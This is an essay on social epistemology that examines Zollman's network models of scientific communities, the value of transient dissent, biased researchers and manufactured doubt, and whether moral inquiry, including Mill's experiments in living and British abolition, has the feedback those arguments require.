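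Researchers had other reasons to abandon the bacterial hypothesis. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could repeat their findings. Surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting a nerve that controls the release of acid. Many doctors blamed stress, especially after the Second World War, when ulcers became common among soldiers. Most of the papers that Radomski and colleagues found came from the United States, so they could have missed bacterial research published elsewhere. But Zollman's account requires that many researchers still took the hypothesis seriously in 1953, and Radomski and colleagues found very little sign of that.

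Radomski and colleagues also doubt that a famous study would mislead everyone so easily, because the more people read it, the more likely one of them is to notice a flaw. Freedberg and Barron had already warned that Palmer's kind of stain was unsuitable, and Palmer cited their paper. Zollman's simulated researchers count one another's results but cannot criticise them. In a real community, sharing results also lets critics examine them, which may undo some of the harm. Radomski and colleagues think it will be hard to find another historical case in which sharing misleading results made scientists drop a better theory.

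Šešelja and Straßer point out in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that many historians have treated 1954 as the turning point, and they argue that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. The ulcer case therefore shows how much a community can lose when nearly everyone stops pursuing an option, but it gives little evidence that people stop because they share too many results. Lykoudis's experience shows that a dissenter who tries the better option may not help anyone else if nobody will publish or believe his results.

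### Stubborn researchers

Zollman's first model made learning simpler than it usually is, because the researchers knew exactly how good the old treatment was and knew that the new one had only a few possible success rates. In his 2010 model, they choose between two methods without knowing the success rate of either, and each rate could be anything from 0 to 1.

Each researcher's belief about a method has the form of a beta distribution, which depends on two numbers, α and β. They work like a record of successes and failures that she has already seen. Her estimate of the method's success rate is α/(α + β). If she then sees s successes in n trials, it becomes

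(α + s)/(α + β + n)

Suppose a researcher estimates that one method succeeds 25 per cent of the time and another 75 per cent. The second estimate is right, but the first method really succeeds 80 per cent of the time. She uses the second method, gets about the results she expected, and has no reason to try the first.

In the simulations, the better method succeeded with probability 0.5 and the worse one with probability 0.499. Zollman drew each researcher's starting values of α and β at random between 0 and 4. In every round, each researcher tried her preferred method 1,000 times and also saw the results of the people linked to her. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everybody was using the better method. Again the cycle did better than the wheel, and the wheel better than the complete network.

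The difference between the methods is so small that if one researcher tries each 1,000 times, the worse one will come out ahead almost half the time. She would need to try each about 1.35 million times for the better one to have a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead. Critics have since asked how much Zollman's result depends on making the problem this hard.

The complete network fails when early results make everyone drop the better method too soon. People who were slower to change their minds might avoid this. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that science needs a little dogmatism for a similar reason. In the 2010 model, a researcher is stubborn if she starts with large values of α and β. Suppose two researchers both estimate a method's success rate at 0.5, but one starts with α and β both equal to 2 and the other with both equal to 3,500. If both then see 480 successes in 1,000 trials,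 the first lowers her estimate to 0.480 and the second only to 0.4975.

Zollman raised the maximum starting value for groups of seven. With a maximum of 1,000, the networks ranked about the same as before. At around 3,000 they performed almost equally well, and at much higher maximums, such as 7,000, the ranking reversed and the complete network did by far the best. Its members no longer dropped a method after a few bad results, and they could see enough evidence to correct their mistaken first opinions.

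The cycle became less reliable as its members became more stubborn. Each member saw only three people's results, including her own, which was often too little evidence to change her mind. Many of these groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counts as a failure. Limited information and stubbornness each help a group keep testing its options, but together they can prevent it from ever agreeing. Zollman suggests that if doctors had been both isolated and stubborn about ulcers, they might still be arguing about them.

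### Diversity that ends

Zollman concludes that these communities benefit from transient diversity, in which people try different options for long enough to test them and then come to agree. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes the same idea as a process in which a community explores rival theories side by side until it can identify the best one and converge on it. The community may lose the better option if this diversity ends too early, and some people will keep using the worse one if it never ends.

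Kitcher did not have to explain how a divided community comes to agree, because everyone can see when one of his methods has worked. The agents in Zollman's simulations never see directly which option is better. They only see results that slightly favour one, so they will agree only if enough of these results reach those who still prefer the other.

According to *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, many of the things that help teams solve complex problems do so by keeping different solutions under consideration for longer before the team reaches a consensus. Besides sparse networks, these include communication errors and people's reluctance to change their habits. Wu and O'Connor add that anything that produces variety can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

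A community therefore needs its dissenters to persist while the question is open and give way once there is enough evidence against them. Mill thought people lose something when a debate ends, even if the right side has won. Zollman's researchers lose nothing by agreeing on the better option, because the model measures only whether they choose it, not whether they understand why it is better.

Dissenters may find it hard to know when to stop. Zollman could tell which of his simulated researchers were being usefully stubborn because he had decided which option was better. But when Priestley and du Toit each defended a theory that most of his colleagues thought the evidence had refuted, neither knew at the time whether he was right.

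## How far does Zollman's result hold up?

Zollman gave the better treatment an advantage of only a tenth of a percentage point, but he thought the cycle would beat the complete network whatever the gap. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, checked this by rerunning his simulations. They compared the two networks over at least 10,000 runs for each setting, varying the gap between the treatments, the number of patients each researcher treats before she revises her opinion, and the number of researchers.

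### Where fewer links stop helping

With ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients a round, the difference between the networks was small. When the old treatment succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 51 per cent, the cycle chose the new treatment less than two percentage points more often than the complete network did. When the new treatment's success rate was 52.5 per cent or higher, there was no difference, because both networks almost always chose it.

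To see why, suppose a researcher gives the new treatment to 1,000 patients, when the old one would be expected to cure 500. If the new treatment's true rate is 50.1 per cent, she will see fewer than 500 recoveries about 46 per cent of the time, so her result is little better than a coin toss. At 51 per cent this happens about 25 per cent of the time, and at 52.5 per cent about 5 per cent. If ten such researchers pool their results at 52.5 per cent, the total will be misleading less than once in a million times. When misleading results are this rare, a complete network does almost no harm by spreading them.

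The number of patients per round matters too. With ten researchers and a success rate of 51 per cent, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's lead grew as they reduced this number. The ten researchers needed about the same number of patients in total, but with fewer per round they reconsidered more often. A doctor who reviews a treatment after every ten patients may drop it during a bad run that would have evened out by the thousandth patient.

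Larger groups collect more evidence in each round, so they have less to gain from limiting links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny gap, the complete network settled on the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, and the cycle did so in every run. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, scientists in a complete network never chose better than those in a cycle, so the results don't reverse Zollman's ranking. But over most of the range they tested, the two groups chose equally well and the cycle only took longer. The cycle's advantage can also be largest where a mistake does the least harm. If two treatments differ by a tenth of a percentage point and a community settles on the worse one, one fewer patient in every thousand recovers.

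Mistakes can do more harm when evidence is scarce for other reasons. Zollman's A, B, C and D gave up a treatment that might cure 60 patients in a hundred because there were only four of them and each test was so small. Many communities that investigate unusual questions are no bigger. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues find it strange to recommend less communication when good data are hard to get. They would prefer researchers to demand more evidence before dropping a theory, or some of them to keep testing it regardless, since everyone could then still use all the data.

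### Researchers who explore, hesitate or argue

Zollman's researchers never try the treatment they think is worse. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman later simulated groups of eight whose members usually chose the option with the best average results but sometimes tried the other one. The cycle earned more on average when members rarely explored, and the complete network earned more when they explored often. If people occasionally test an option they doubt, a few bad results cannot stop them from gathering evidence about it, so sharing all their results does no harm. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the comparison with members who explored 5 or 35 per cent of the time. In both cases, the differences between the networks shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

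Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, changed several assumptions in Zollman's 2010 model, including how scientists interact and how they choose a theory to work on. In one version, cautious scientists do not abandon a theory as soon as it falls behind. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, reports that with this "rational inertia" the cycle no longer did better than the complete network, even when the problem was hard. Letting the scientists criticise one another did not help the complete network catch up unless they were also cautious. Perhaps criticism comes too late for a scientist who has already switched theories.

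Borg and colleagues modelled science differently. Their simulated scientists explore rival theories, each made up of arguments. An argument in one theory can attack an argument in another, and further arguments can answer the attack. The best theory is the one that can answer every attack, but the scientists don't know at the start which one it is. In simulations under many different conditions, better-connected scientists were more likely to agree on the best theory.

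Šešelja traces this result to two features of the model. First, scientists who work on one theory also learn about its rival. For example, a chemist who weighs a metal before and after burning it learns something about both phlogiston and oxygen. In Zollman's model, researchers learn nothing about the new treatment while they use the old one. Second, scientists who know only part of the debate are likely to misjudge it, and sparse networks leave more scientists in that position. For example, a doctor in the 1950s who had read Palmer's study of stomach samples, but not the earlier warning about his kind of stain, was likely to trust the study too much.

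The communities in these models differ too much for any one rule about communication to suit them all. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared the effects of network density, community size, strength of prior beliefs, methods of learning, and weak ties between groups. They concluded that reducing connections is only one of several ways to make a community more accurate, and that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources.

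### Problems with many peaks

In a bandit problem, each option is good or bad independently of the others. Many real problems consist of several choices that affect one another, and modellers often represent these with an NK landscape, where N is the number of components in a solution and K measures how much the value of each component depends on the others. Biologists used such landscapes first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*.

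As an invented example, suppose parents must decide whether to smack their children and whether to explain the rules. Each combination has a score for how well the children turn out.

| | Do not explain rules | Explain rules |
|---|---|---|
| Smack | 6 | 5 |
| Do not smack | 4 | 9 |

Parents who smack without explaining the rules will do worse if they change either habit alone, so they will go back. They are on a local peak, and can reach 9 only by changing both habits at once or by copying somebody who already has. If K were zero, explaining the rules would add the same amount whether or not the parents smacked, so they could find the best combination by improving one habit at a time. Twenty yes-or-no choices give more than a million combinations, and when K is high the landscape is what modellers call rugged, meaning that it has many local peaks.

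A researcher who drops the better treatment in a bandit problem has misjudged it, but these parents are right that each small change would be worse. More evidence about those changes would therefore not help them. They need to learn about a very different combination that somebody else is trying.

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups on landscapes like this. Each member copied a neighbour who was doing better or, if there was none, tried a small change of her own. Well-connected groups improved quickly, but their members soon all settled on the same peak. Less connected groups took longer but ended higher.

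The philosopher Jingyi Wu showed in "Better than Best" (2024) that a group can get a similar benefit by changing how its members copy one another. In her simulations, groups whose members picked at random from the solutions better than their own could end up doing better than groups whose members always copied the best solution they could see. Suppose a woman's solution scores 5 and her colleagues' solutions score 6, 7 and 9. If everybody copies the 9, the other solutions disappear. If some people copy the 6 or the 7, they may find that one of these leads to a 12. Nobody in Wu's groups has to adopt a worse solution than her own or remain ignorant of what the others are doing.

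In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Paul Smaldino and colleagues apply their principle to NK landscapes as well as bandit problems. They argue that groups can preserve variety by searching more widely or by slowing the spread of information, both of which take extra time. The exceptions are mostly problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members do not really share a goal. In simulations by Borg and colleagues, however, diversity was associated with success only under certain conditions, and how scientists evaluated theories sometimes mattered more.

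### Groups of people in the laboratory

Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone (2008) had small groups of students guess numbers to find those with high hidden scores. After each round, students saw their own score and the guesses and scores of their neighbours in a network. Groups with more long-range links did best on problems that needed little exploration, but groups whose links formed local cliques did better when the problem needed a broad search. *Environmental uncertainty affects the optimal structure of information-sharing networks* describes simulations based on this experiment. In these simulations, full connection worked best when the quality of a find was predictable, but a network with mostly local links and a few long ones did better when quality varied at random.

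Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran a larger study with a different result. In 256 sessions on the web, groups of 16 people drilled for oil on an imaginary map. Every player could see the choices and earnings of three others, so the networks all had the same number of links, but information could cross some of them in fewer steps. The map had features that earlier work suggested would favour the slower networks, but players in the faster networks earned more. Šešelja points out that players could copy a neighbour's good spot and still go on searching for themselves.

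In an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), groups of six people, some fully connected and others only partly, combined ingredients to make imaginary remedies. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was most successful, and soon all worked the same way. The partly connected groups kept several approaches going and developed complex remedies that no fully connected group found. But the best remedies in this task required people to combine the products of two separate lines of development, so a group that had dropped one of the lines could not reach them. The experiment shows that partial connection can preserve such lines, but not how often real problems need them.

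In all three experiments, people received a score straight after each attempt and could judge it for themselves. The groups were also much smaller than a profession or a town. Zollman (2025) says researchers might be able to change the network among five or ten people in a laboratory, but that doing so would be hard for thousands and impossible on the scale of social media. He gives this as a reason to rely on models, but it also means that laboratory tests cannot easily check those models for communities of the size that matters most.

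### Dissenters who mislead

Every dissenter discussed so far has wanted to find the right answer, or at least has reported honest results. In 2015 Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added to Zollman's model a researcher whose results always favour the worse treatment, whatever the others find. They had in mind drug companies that pay for research on their own products. One such researcher can prevent the whole community from ever settling on the truth.

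More links help in this case. Suppose the new treatment cures 60 patients in a hundred, the old one cures 50, and the biased researcher always reports that the new one cures 20. In a cycle, a neighbour of the biased researcher who tests the new treatment sees her own 60 cures, 60 from her other neighbour and 20 from the biased researcher. The total is 140 cures in 300, which is under half, so the old treatment seems better. In a complete network of ten, if the nine honest researchers all test the new treatment, everyone sees 560 cures in 1,000, so the honest results outweigh the false ones.

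Holman and Bruner also let researchers learn whom to trust, by giving less weight to colleagues whose results look improbable given their own beliefs. This can isolate a biased researcher, but honest dissenters' results also look improbable. Doctors who believed that acid caused ulcers could have used the same rule to ignore John Lykoudis and his antibiotics. Somebody would have had to repeat his work to distinguish him from a biased researcher.

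In a later paper, Holman and Bruner showed that a company can skew research without corrupting anyone, by funding honest scientists whose methods happen to produce results it likes. Their work then grows faster than everyone else's. A variety of methods would normally protect a community, but here it gives the company more to choose from.

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) asked when dissent in science does harm. Their main example is climate science, where oil companies and their allies have tried to "manufacture doubt" about global warming, as tobacco companies did about smoking. Scientists have to spend time answering objections that they have already answered, and some avoid the subject or soften their conclusions because they fear personal attacks. Biddle and Leuschner argue that dissenting research is harmful when four conditions hold:

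1. Wrongly rejecting the accepted conclusion would probably have severe consequences.
2. The research breaks established scientific standards.
3. It takes more care to spare producers a false alarm than to protect the public from a real danger.
4. These two risks fall on different people.

Tobacco research that failed to meet scientific standards would satisfy all four conditions. A false alarm about smoking would have cost the companies money, while missing the danger killed smokers. Barry Marshall also broke the usual standards when he drank a solution of bacteria, but the other conditions did not hold, and he took the risk himself.

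Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that criteria like these can't reliably identify harmful dissent, and that trying to identify it may discourage useful critics. The second condition is the weakest, since the majority usually sets the standards. But Biddle and Leuschner judge dissenters by how they carry out their research and who bears its risks, and neither test requires assuming that the majority is right. Biddle and Leuschner's account also doesn't require anyone to silence the tobacco companies, whose opponents can respond by publishing who paid for the research.

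### Choosing a way to keep variety

Wu and O'Connor compare the ways of preserving variety that modellers have proposed or discovered, some of which no community should want.

| What preserves variety | Drawback | Wu and O'Connor's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication between scientists | Slows learning and may leave the community divided | Seldom worth it, except for short periods |
| Stubbornness, or favouring evidence for one's own view | Strong forms divide the community for good | Risky to encourage |
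| Distrust between social groups | Too much of it prevents learning | Recruit more varied people, but do not encourage distrust |
| Ignoring the results of marginalised researchers | Unjust, and those who ignore them may never find the truth | Promote the work of these researchers |
| Companies keeping their research secret | Companies benefit from public research and give nothing back | Require companies to share it |
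| Grants for less promising ideas | Recipients risk having little to show for their work | The most direct remedy, if the community compensates them |

In the row about marginalised researchers, a dominant group ignores another group's results, while the ignored group reads everything. The dominant group has less evidence, so its members take longer to agree and test more options in the meantime. The ignored researchers learn from all these tests and reach the truth more often, although they may get little credit for it. The same thing happens when companies read public research and hide their own. In both cases, people test a wider variety of options because some of them lack evidence, and those who lack it are worse off.

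A short period of isolation can be useful. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams each produced an image of a black hole, using different methods, before comparing their images. Because the teams had not influenced one another, their agreement was better evidence that the image was right. However, they were all studying the same question, and isolation protected variety in their methods more than in their theories.

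Wu and O'Connor prefer that funding bodies support some unpopular research. A funding body could give most of its money to promising ideas and some to doubtful ones, as a gambler might sometimes play the machine that looks worse. When experts disagree about which ideas are doubtful, it could perhaps choose by lottery. Such a body would resemble Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, but with much less knowledge and a limited budget. In the United States, businesses pay for about 72 per cent of research and development, so public funders control only a small part of it. Funders also face an ethical limit, because doctors should not give patients a treatment they are confident is worse.

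### Two theories in one mind

These methods all spread rival views over different people. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought scientists should keep incompatible theories in play, because a theory's failures often show up only when there is a rival to compare it with. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) presents a model in which one person can keep rival theories in play. Its "pluralist" agents hold two theories of burning, phlogiston and oxygen, with beliefs about what each predicts and a separate degree of support for each. "Monist" agents see the same evidence, but have only one set of estimates and no rival theories to choose between.

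In one simulation, sixteen pluralist agents first saw solids lose mass when burned. After 80 rounds, the solids began to gain mass instead. By then the agents favoured phlogiston. They continued to do so for a time, then became uncertain and finally switched to oxygen. Monists can adjust their estimates of the mass, but they do not change theories.

Other simulations varied what agents told one another. In one, eight agents observed only how much gas a burning solid absorbed, and eight observed only its change in mass. When they shared their predictions under each theory but not which theory they favoured, the first group settled on phlogiston and the second on oxygen. When they also shared their support for the theories, both groups settled on oxygen. In a third simulation, four well-informed agents and twenty with weak evidence communicated after the evidence had changed. The twenty became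 nearly certain of the oxygen theory only if the agents shared their support. Sharing only predictions made the twenty slightly better at predicting, but slower to change theory than if nobody had communicated.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need pluralist agents. Their simulations support a narrower claim, that a community's predictions and its choice of theory can change at different speeds and through different messages. They acknowledge that they did not test whether it helps to keep a theory that has fallen out of favour, since both theories were always available. Their agents also do not choose their experiments and receive evidence whatever they believe, so they cannot make the mistake that Zollman's researchers made. For the same reason, revision unsurprisingly spread faster through a complete network than through a cycle or a network of separate communities.

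### Fewer links or more patience

Zollman's work suggested that a community that cares more about accuracy than speed should limit how much its members hear from one another. That advice is fragile. Šešelja concludes that a high flow of information could make a community drop the better theory too early if the problem is difficult, nothing else preserves variety, and work on one theory reveals nothing about its rivals; there may be further conditions. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues that simulations like these do not yet justify conclusions about actual science. Anyone using Zollman's result to defend keeping people apart would first have to show that their community meets all these conditions. Limiting communication would also make a biased source harder to detect.

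The claim that some temporary variety helps on hard problems is much more robust. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it held in all the models they discussed, including those where a complete network did best. It assumes little more than that people must keep trying an option to learn about it. On a rugged landscape, they may also need someone to work far from the popular solution. These reasons do not establish how many people should persist or for how long, and they give little support to variety on easy problems.

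A community can have this variety even if everyone hears all the evidence, provided that some people go on testing an option for a while after the others have lost faith in it. These dissenters are useful because they keep testing, and they still have to report their failures as honestly as their successes.

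## Does moral inquiry have the feedback these arguments need?

A doctor who keeps using an unpopular treatment helps her colleagues because they can see whether her patients recover. The couple who refuse to smack their children can help their town in the same way only if the neighbours can learn something about right and wrong from what happens in their house. Kitcher and Zollman described communities in which this kind of learning is possible, and they took four things for granted:

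1. Some answers are better than others.
2. Acting on a view produces evidence about it.
3. People can recognise success when they see it.
4. When the evidence is good enough, people can come to agree.

Mill needs much the same, since he thought that people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience.

### What it means to be right about morality

Suppose everyone in the town approves of smacking. Whether they could all be mistaken depends on what moral judgments are about.

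Moral realists say that smacking is right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of it, but they have difficulty explaining how anyone could find out. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared two observations. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton passed through. The proton is part of the best explanation of what she saw. Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and judges that it is wrong. We can explain his judgment by his eyesight and upbringing, without supposing that the act really was wrong. If moral facts never affect what people observe, no experiment can detect them. Joshua Cohen's "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997) offers one reply, that the injustice of slavery helps to explain why it ended. A system that violates people's basic interests gives them reason to resist it, and is hard to defend to outsiders.

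Constructivists think that moral truth depends on what people would accept under suitable conditions. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The town might then be unanimous and still be wrong, perhaps because nobody had asked the children. Elizabeth Anderson, who holds a view of this kind, describes moral inquiry as finding out what people "can will together" in an interview for the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*. On her view, a slave who ran away supplied evidence against slavery by showing that he did not accept it. A patient who refuses a drug gives no such evidence about whether it works. But slaveholders did not accept abolition either, so constructivists have to say whose refusal is reasonable, and the two sides are likely to disagree about that too.

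Expressivists think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval of smacking, and does not describe a fact. Simon Blackburn argues that such a judgment can still be mistaken. On his account, a mother who says "I may be wrong about smacking" is allowing that some improvement in her outlook, such as more information or more sympathy, would change her mind. A dissenter can help bring about that improvement. In "Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error" (2007), Andy Egan objected that one of her moral beliefs might be so deep that no improvement would dislodge it. Blackburn would then have to say that this belief cannot be mistaken, although other people's deepest beliefs can be. That is close to the infallibility that Mill accused censors of assuming. In practice, though, she cannot tell which of her beliefs are that deep until she has heard the objections to them.

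The arguments for dissent fail on the view that an act is wrong if and only if the society where it occurs disapproves of it. An early opponent of slavery would then have been mistaken to call it wrong until he had persuaded enough people, and his society could have learned nothing from him about right and wrong.

### Trying out a way of life

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill extends his argument from opinions to conduct. As long as people are imperfect, he says, there should be different "experiments of living", so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". He regards customs as evidence of what other people have learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or its lessons may not suit someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. Mill expects few experiments to improve on established practice,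 but he thinks those few are important enough to justify tolerating the rest.

Mill also holds that people may act on their opinions only at their own risk and without injuring others. A man may give up meat or join a commune, but he may not test a theory of discipline on his neighbour's children.

Anderson's "John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living" (1991) explains how such an experiment could test a moral theory. Her model experiment is Mill's own life, as Schliesser points out in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024). Mill's father raised him on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that one pleasure is better than another only if there is more of it. At twenty Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he worked for came about, and realised that he would not. He fell into a long depression and recovered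 partly by reading Wordsworth's poems. Afterwards he believed that some pleasures are higher than others and that a good life requires cultivating the feelings.

On Anderson's reading, Mill's crisis counted against Bentham's theory because the theory could neither explain the crisis nor help him out of it, while his new view did both. This gives a test that a conception of the good can fail. The crisis is still weak evidence, since Mill was the only subject and also judged the result. Young people who work as hard as he did may become depressed whatever they believe about pleasure.

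The test also concerns only what is good for the person who takes it. A planter who lived contentedly on his slaves' labour would have passed, so such experiments cannot settle what people owe one another. Other readers of Mill give the experiments a wider purpose. Schliesser quotes Ryan Muldoon's view that they are the "engine of social progress" and can show why existing arrangements work as well as they do. For example, when a commune fails because nobody washes up, its members learn something about why families assign chores.

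In *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) consider acts that might wrong somebody. They imagine that you usually lie to a friend when she asks about an ugly dress, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt but thanks you and changes, exactly as you predicted. You notice that you don't feel you have done anything wrong, so you become less confident that honesty is wrong in such cases. The evidence is your own moral intuition, which they admit is messy and may be biased.

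Popper and Hänni argue that imagining the case is not enough, since it is easy to stop thinking about an imaginary problem before reaching an answer. They cite a 2018 study in which some participants believed they were really choosing between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five mice be shocked. These participants were more willing to shock the one mouse than those who only imagined the choice. Popper and Hänni note that the study was small. The result suggests that real choices differ from imagined ones, but a person under pressure may judge worse than someone who has time to think.

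### Emancipation as a test

Anderson's 2014 lecture on British abolition deals with both what people owe to one another and an experiment on a whole society. Before Britain freed its slaves, many people assumed that freed slaves would work only enough to stay alive and that the colonies' economies would collapse. According to Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments*, Anderson argues that emancipation proved them wrong, since wages could induce people to work. The assumption had rested largely on the belief that black people were naturally lazy. Its failure made it easier to see that slavery, not nature, had produced the behaviour planters complained of.

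Many people had excused slavery with a prediction about what would happen without it, and emancipation tested that prediction. The result does not show that slavery was wrong, and slavery would have been wrong even if freed people had produced no sugar. But many moral views rest on predictions like this, including the town's view that children who are never smacked grow up wild.

People who benefit from a practice are poor judges of it. Anderson does not think slaveholders were all hypocrites. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells her example of John Newton, a religious man who captained slave ships without moral scruples and looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun. Even opponents of slavery could be biased. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, but thought slaves should wait,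 in many cases for decades, so that their owners would not face ruin. Anderson thinks he would never have accepted such a delay for white women.

Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention, in which the people who suffer under a rule complain about it, demand a change and disrupt its ordinary working. Slaves broke tools, left plantations without permission and escaped. Anderson answers Fitzhugh's claim that American slaves lived better than free workers by pointing out that slaves kept fleeing north and no free workers went south asking to be enslaved. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that in Britain, local societies across the country sent petitions to Parliament, and people of every class boycotted sugar grown by slaves. This pressure and the resistance of enslaved people in the colonies led Parliament to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

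People disagreed about what emancipation showed, however. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half in the years after its slaves became free, while output in Barbados, where freed people could find little land of their own, held steady and later rose. Many planters took the Jamaican figures as proof that black people would not work. But many of the freed people had left the estates and were working hard on their own plots, which the planters did not count. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that people disagreed about what the experiments with free labour in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States were testing. The freed people's demands helped to settle what freedom should mean, partly corrected racist beliefs about them, and won them more freedom than many white abolitionists had planned to give them.

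American reformers used the results of British emancipation. *Jubilee's Experiment* describes a day of speeches in 1854 at which every speaker praised it and stressed its importance for the struggle against American slavery. One side's experiment can therefore help people elsewhere, although Americans who favoured slavery could point to the fall in Jamaica's sugar production.

Anderson's history is good evidence that argument among the powerful can leave their bias in place, but it does not show that contention is always needed. She opens *The Quest for Free Labor* with William Brisbane, a slaveholder who in 1835 met an argument against slavery that he could not refute. Laws now protect animals from cruelty, though animals did not organise to demand them. Events that had little to do with evidence also mattered. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, links the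 start of the British campaign in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Contention can also serve a bad cause, since people can march, boycott and petition to keep others down.

### Progress without a known destination

To call abolition progress, we seem to need to know already that slavery is wrong. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) tries to avoid assuming the answer by judging how a society changed its mind. If the change came from a process that reduces bias or tests a rule in practice, we have some reason to think it an improvement. Similarly, we trust a drug trial because of its method, before we know whether the drug works.

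Kitcher defends a related view in two books written long after his paper on chemists. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he treats ethics as a social technology that human beings began to develop tens of thousands of years ago. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about one another, but not reliably. One might ignore another's hunger and keep all the food, and the quarrels that followed could break up the group. Rules of conduct reduced such failures. Moral progress, for Kitcher, means solving such problems better, much as telephones have improved without approaching some perfect telephone. He counts a moral claim as true if people would adopt it in making progress and keep it through all later progress.

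However, ending a quarrel can hide the problem behind it. If a caste system were so strict that the lowest caste no longer complained, few people would call this progress. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher therefore puts more weight on method. He argues that people should settle a moral complaint as they would if everyone affected talked it over, using the best available information and each looking for an outcome that all the others could live with. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) takes this theory as a test case for the idea that using a good method might be what moral progress consists in, as well as a way to achieve it.

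In Kitcher's chemistry example, the chemists already knew what problem they wanted to solve, and dissent was useful because someone needed to try the less popular method. In his later work, dissent helps reveal problems, because a society may not know it has one until somebody complains. If the society punishes people who complain, a lack of complaints is not evidence that all is well.

Gerald Gaus was less hopeful that people could recognise improvements together. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he pictures possible societies as points on a rugged landscape, where similar societies are close together and the height of each point shows how just it is. We know most about societies like our own, so a reformer may have to choose between a nearby improvement she can be fairly sure of and a distant ideal that may be much more just but that she understands less well. Getting to the ideal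 may also mean first making society less just. If every small reform made society more just, she would not need an ideal, because she could keep making small reforms. If the landscape had no pattern, she could not work out from the highest peak's location which societies near it were good.

People with different perspectives could help one another search for a more just society, since a socialist may notice a possible improvement that a libertarian has missed. But they also disagree about what makes a society just, so one may think highly of a society that the other thinks unjust. Gaus concludes that the diversity that helps a society search for an ideal also makes it harder for its members to use what the others find. He would give up the search for a shared ideal and look for rules under which people with different ideals can live together and learn from one another where they can.

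His point is most serious for Zollman's kind of dissenter, whose results help others only if they agree about what counts as success. It is less serious when people reject the same practice for different reasons. A Christian who thought slavery a sin and an economist who thought it inefficient could support the same law against it.

Agreement may also come after a change. Fuerstein notes that American courts ordered schools to desegregate in 1954 against massive opposition, which faded only over many years, and that same-sex marriage gained broad support only after major victories in legislatures and courts. He thinks people's feelings represent the concerns of others badly until they have had the right kind of contact with them. New laws change who meets whom and on what terms, and so give people experience that argument could not.

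But people also get used to bad laws. After southern US states introduced segregation, many white children grew up thinking it was natural. So later approval of a practice is good evidence only if it comes from people who know the alternative, including those the practice might harm.

### The Quakers of Pennsylvania

Quakers were among the first religious groups to forbid their members to own slaves, after arguing about it for nearly ninety years. In 1688 four men from Germantown, near Philadelphia, sent their local meeting a protest against slavery, asking their fellow Quakers how they would like to be treated that way. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it upwards, until the Yearly Meeting, the highest Quaker body in the region, declined to act.

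Benjamin Lay took up the cause in the 1730s. He was a former sailor who had seen slavery while keeping a shop in Barbados. In a book that Benjamin Franklin printed for him, he called slaveholding Quakers apostates. In 1738 the Quakers disowned him, ending his membership. At that year's Yearly Meeting he stood up in a military coat and ran a sword through a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice, which spattered the people near him. He told them that God would shed the blood of those who enslaved their fellow creatures. The Yearly Meeting publicly disclaimed both Lay and his book.

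Besides denouncing slavery, Lay made his own clothes and refused to use anything that slaves had produced. Roberts Vaux, who wrote a short life of him in 1815, tells how Lay once kept a neighbour's small son at his house all day without telling the parents. When they came in great distress to look for the boy, Lay said that he was safe, and that they could now imagine the sorrow of the parents whose daughter they held as a slave.

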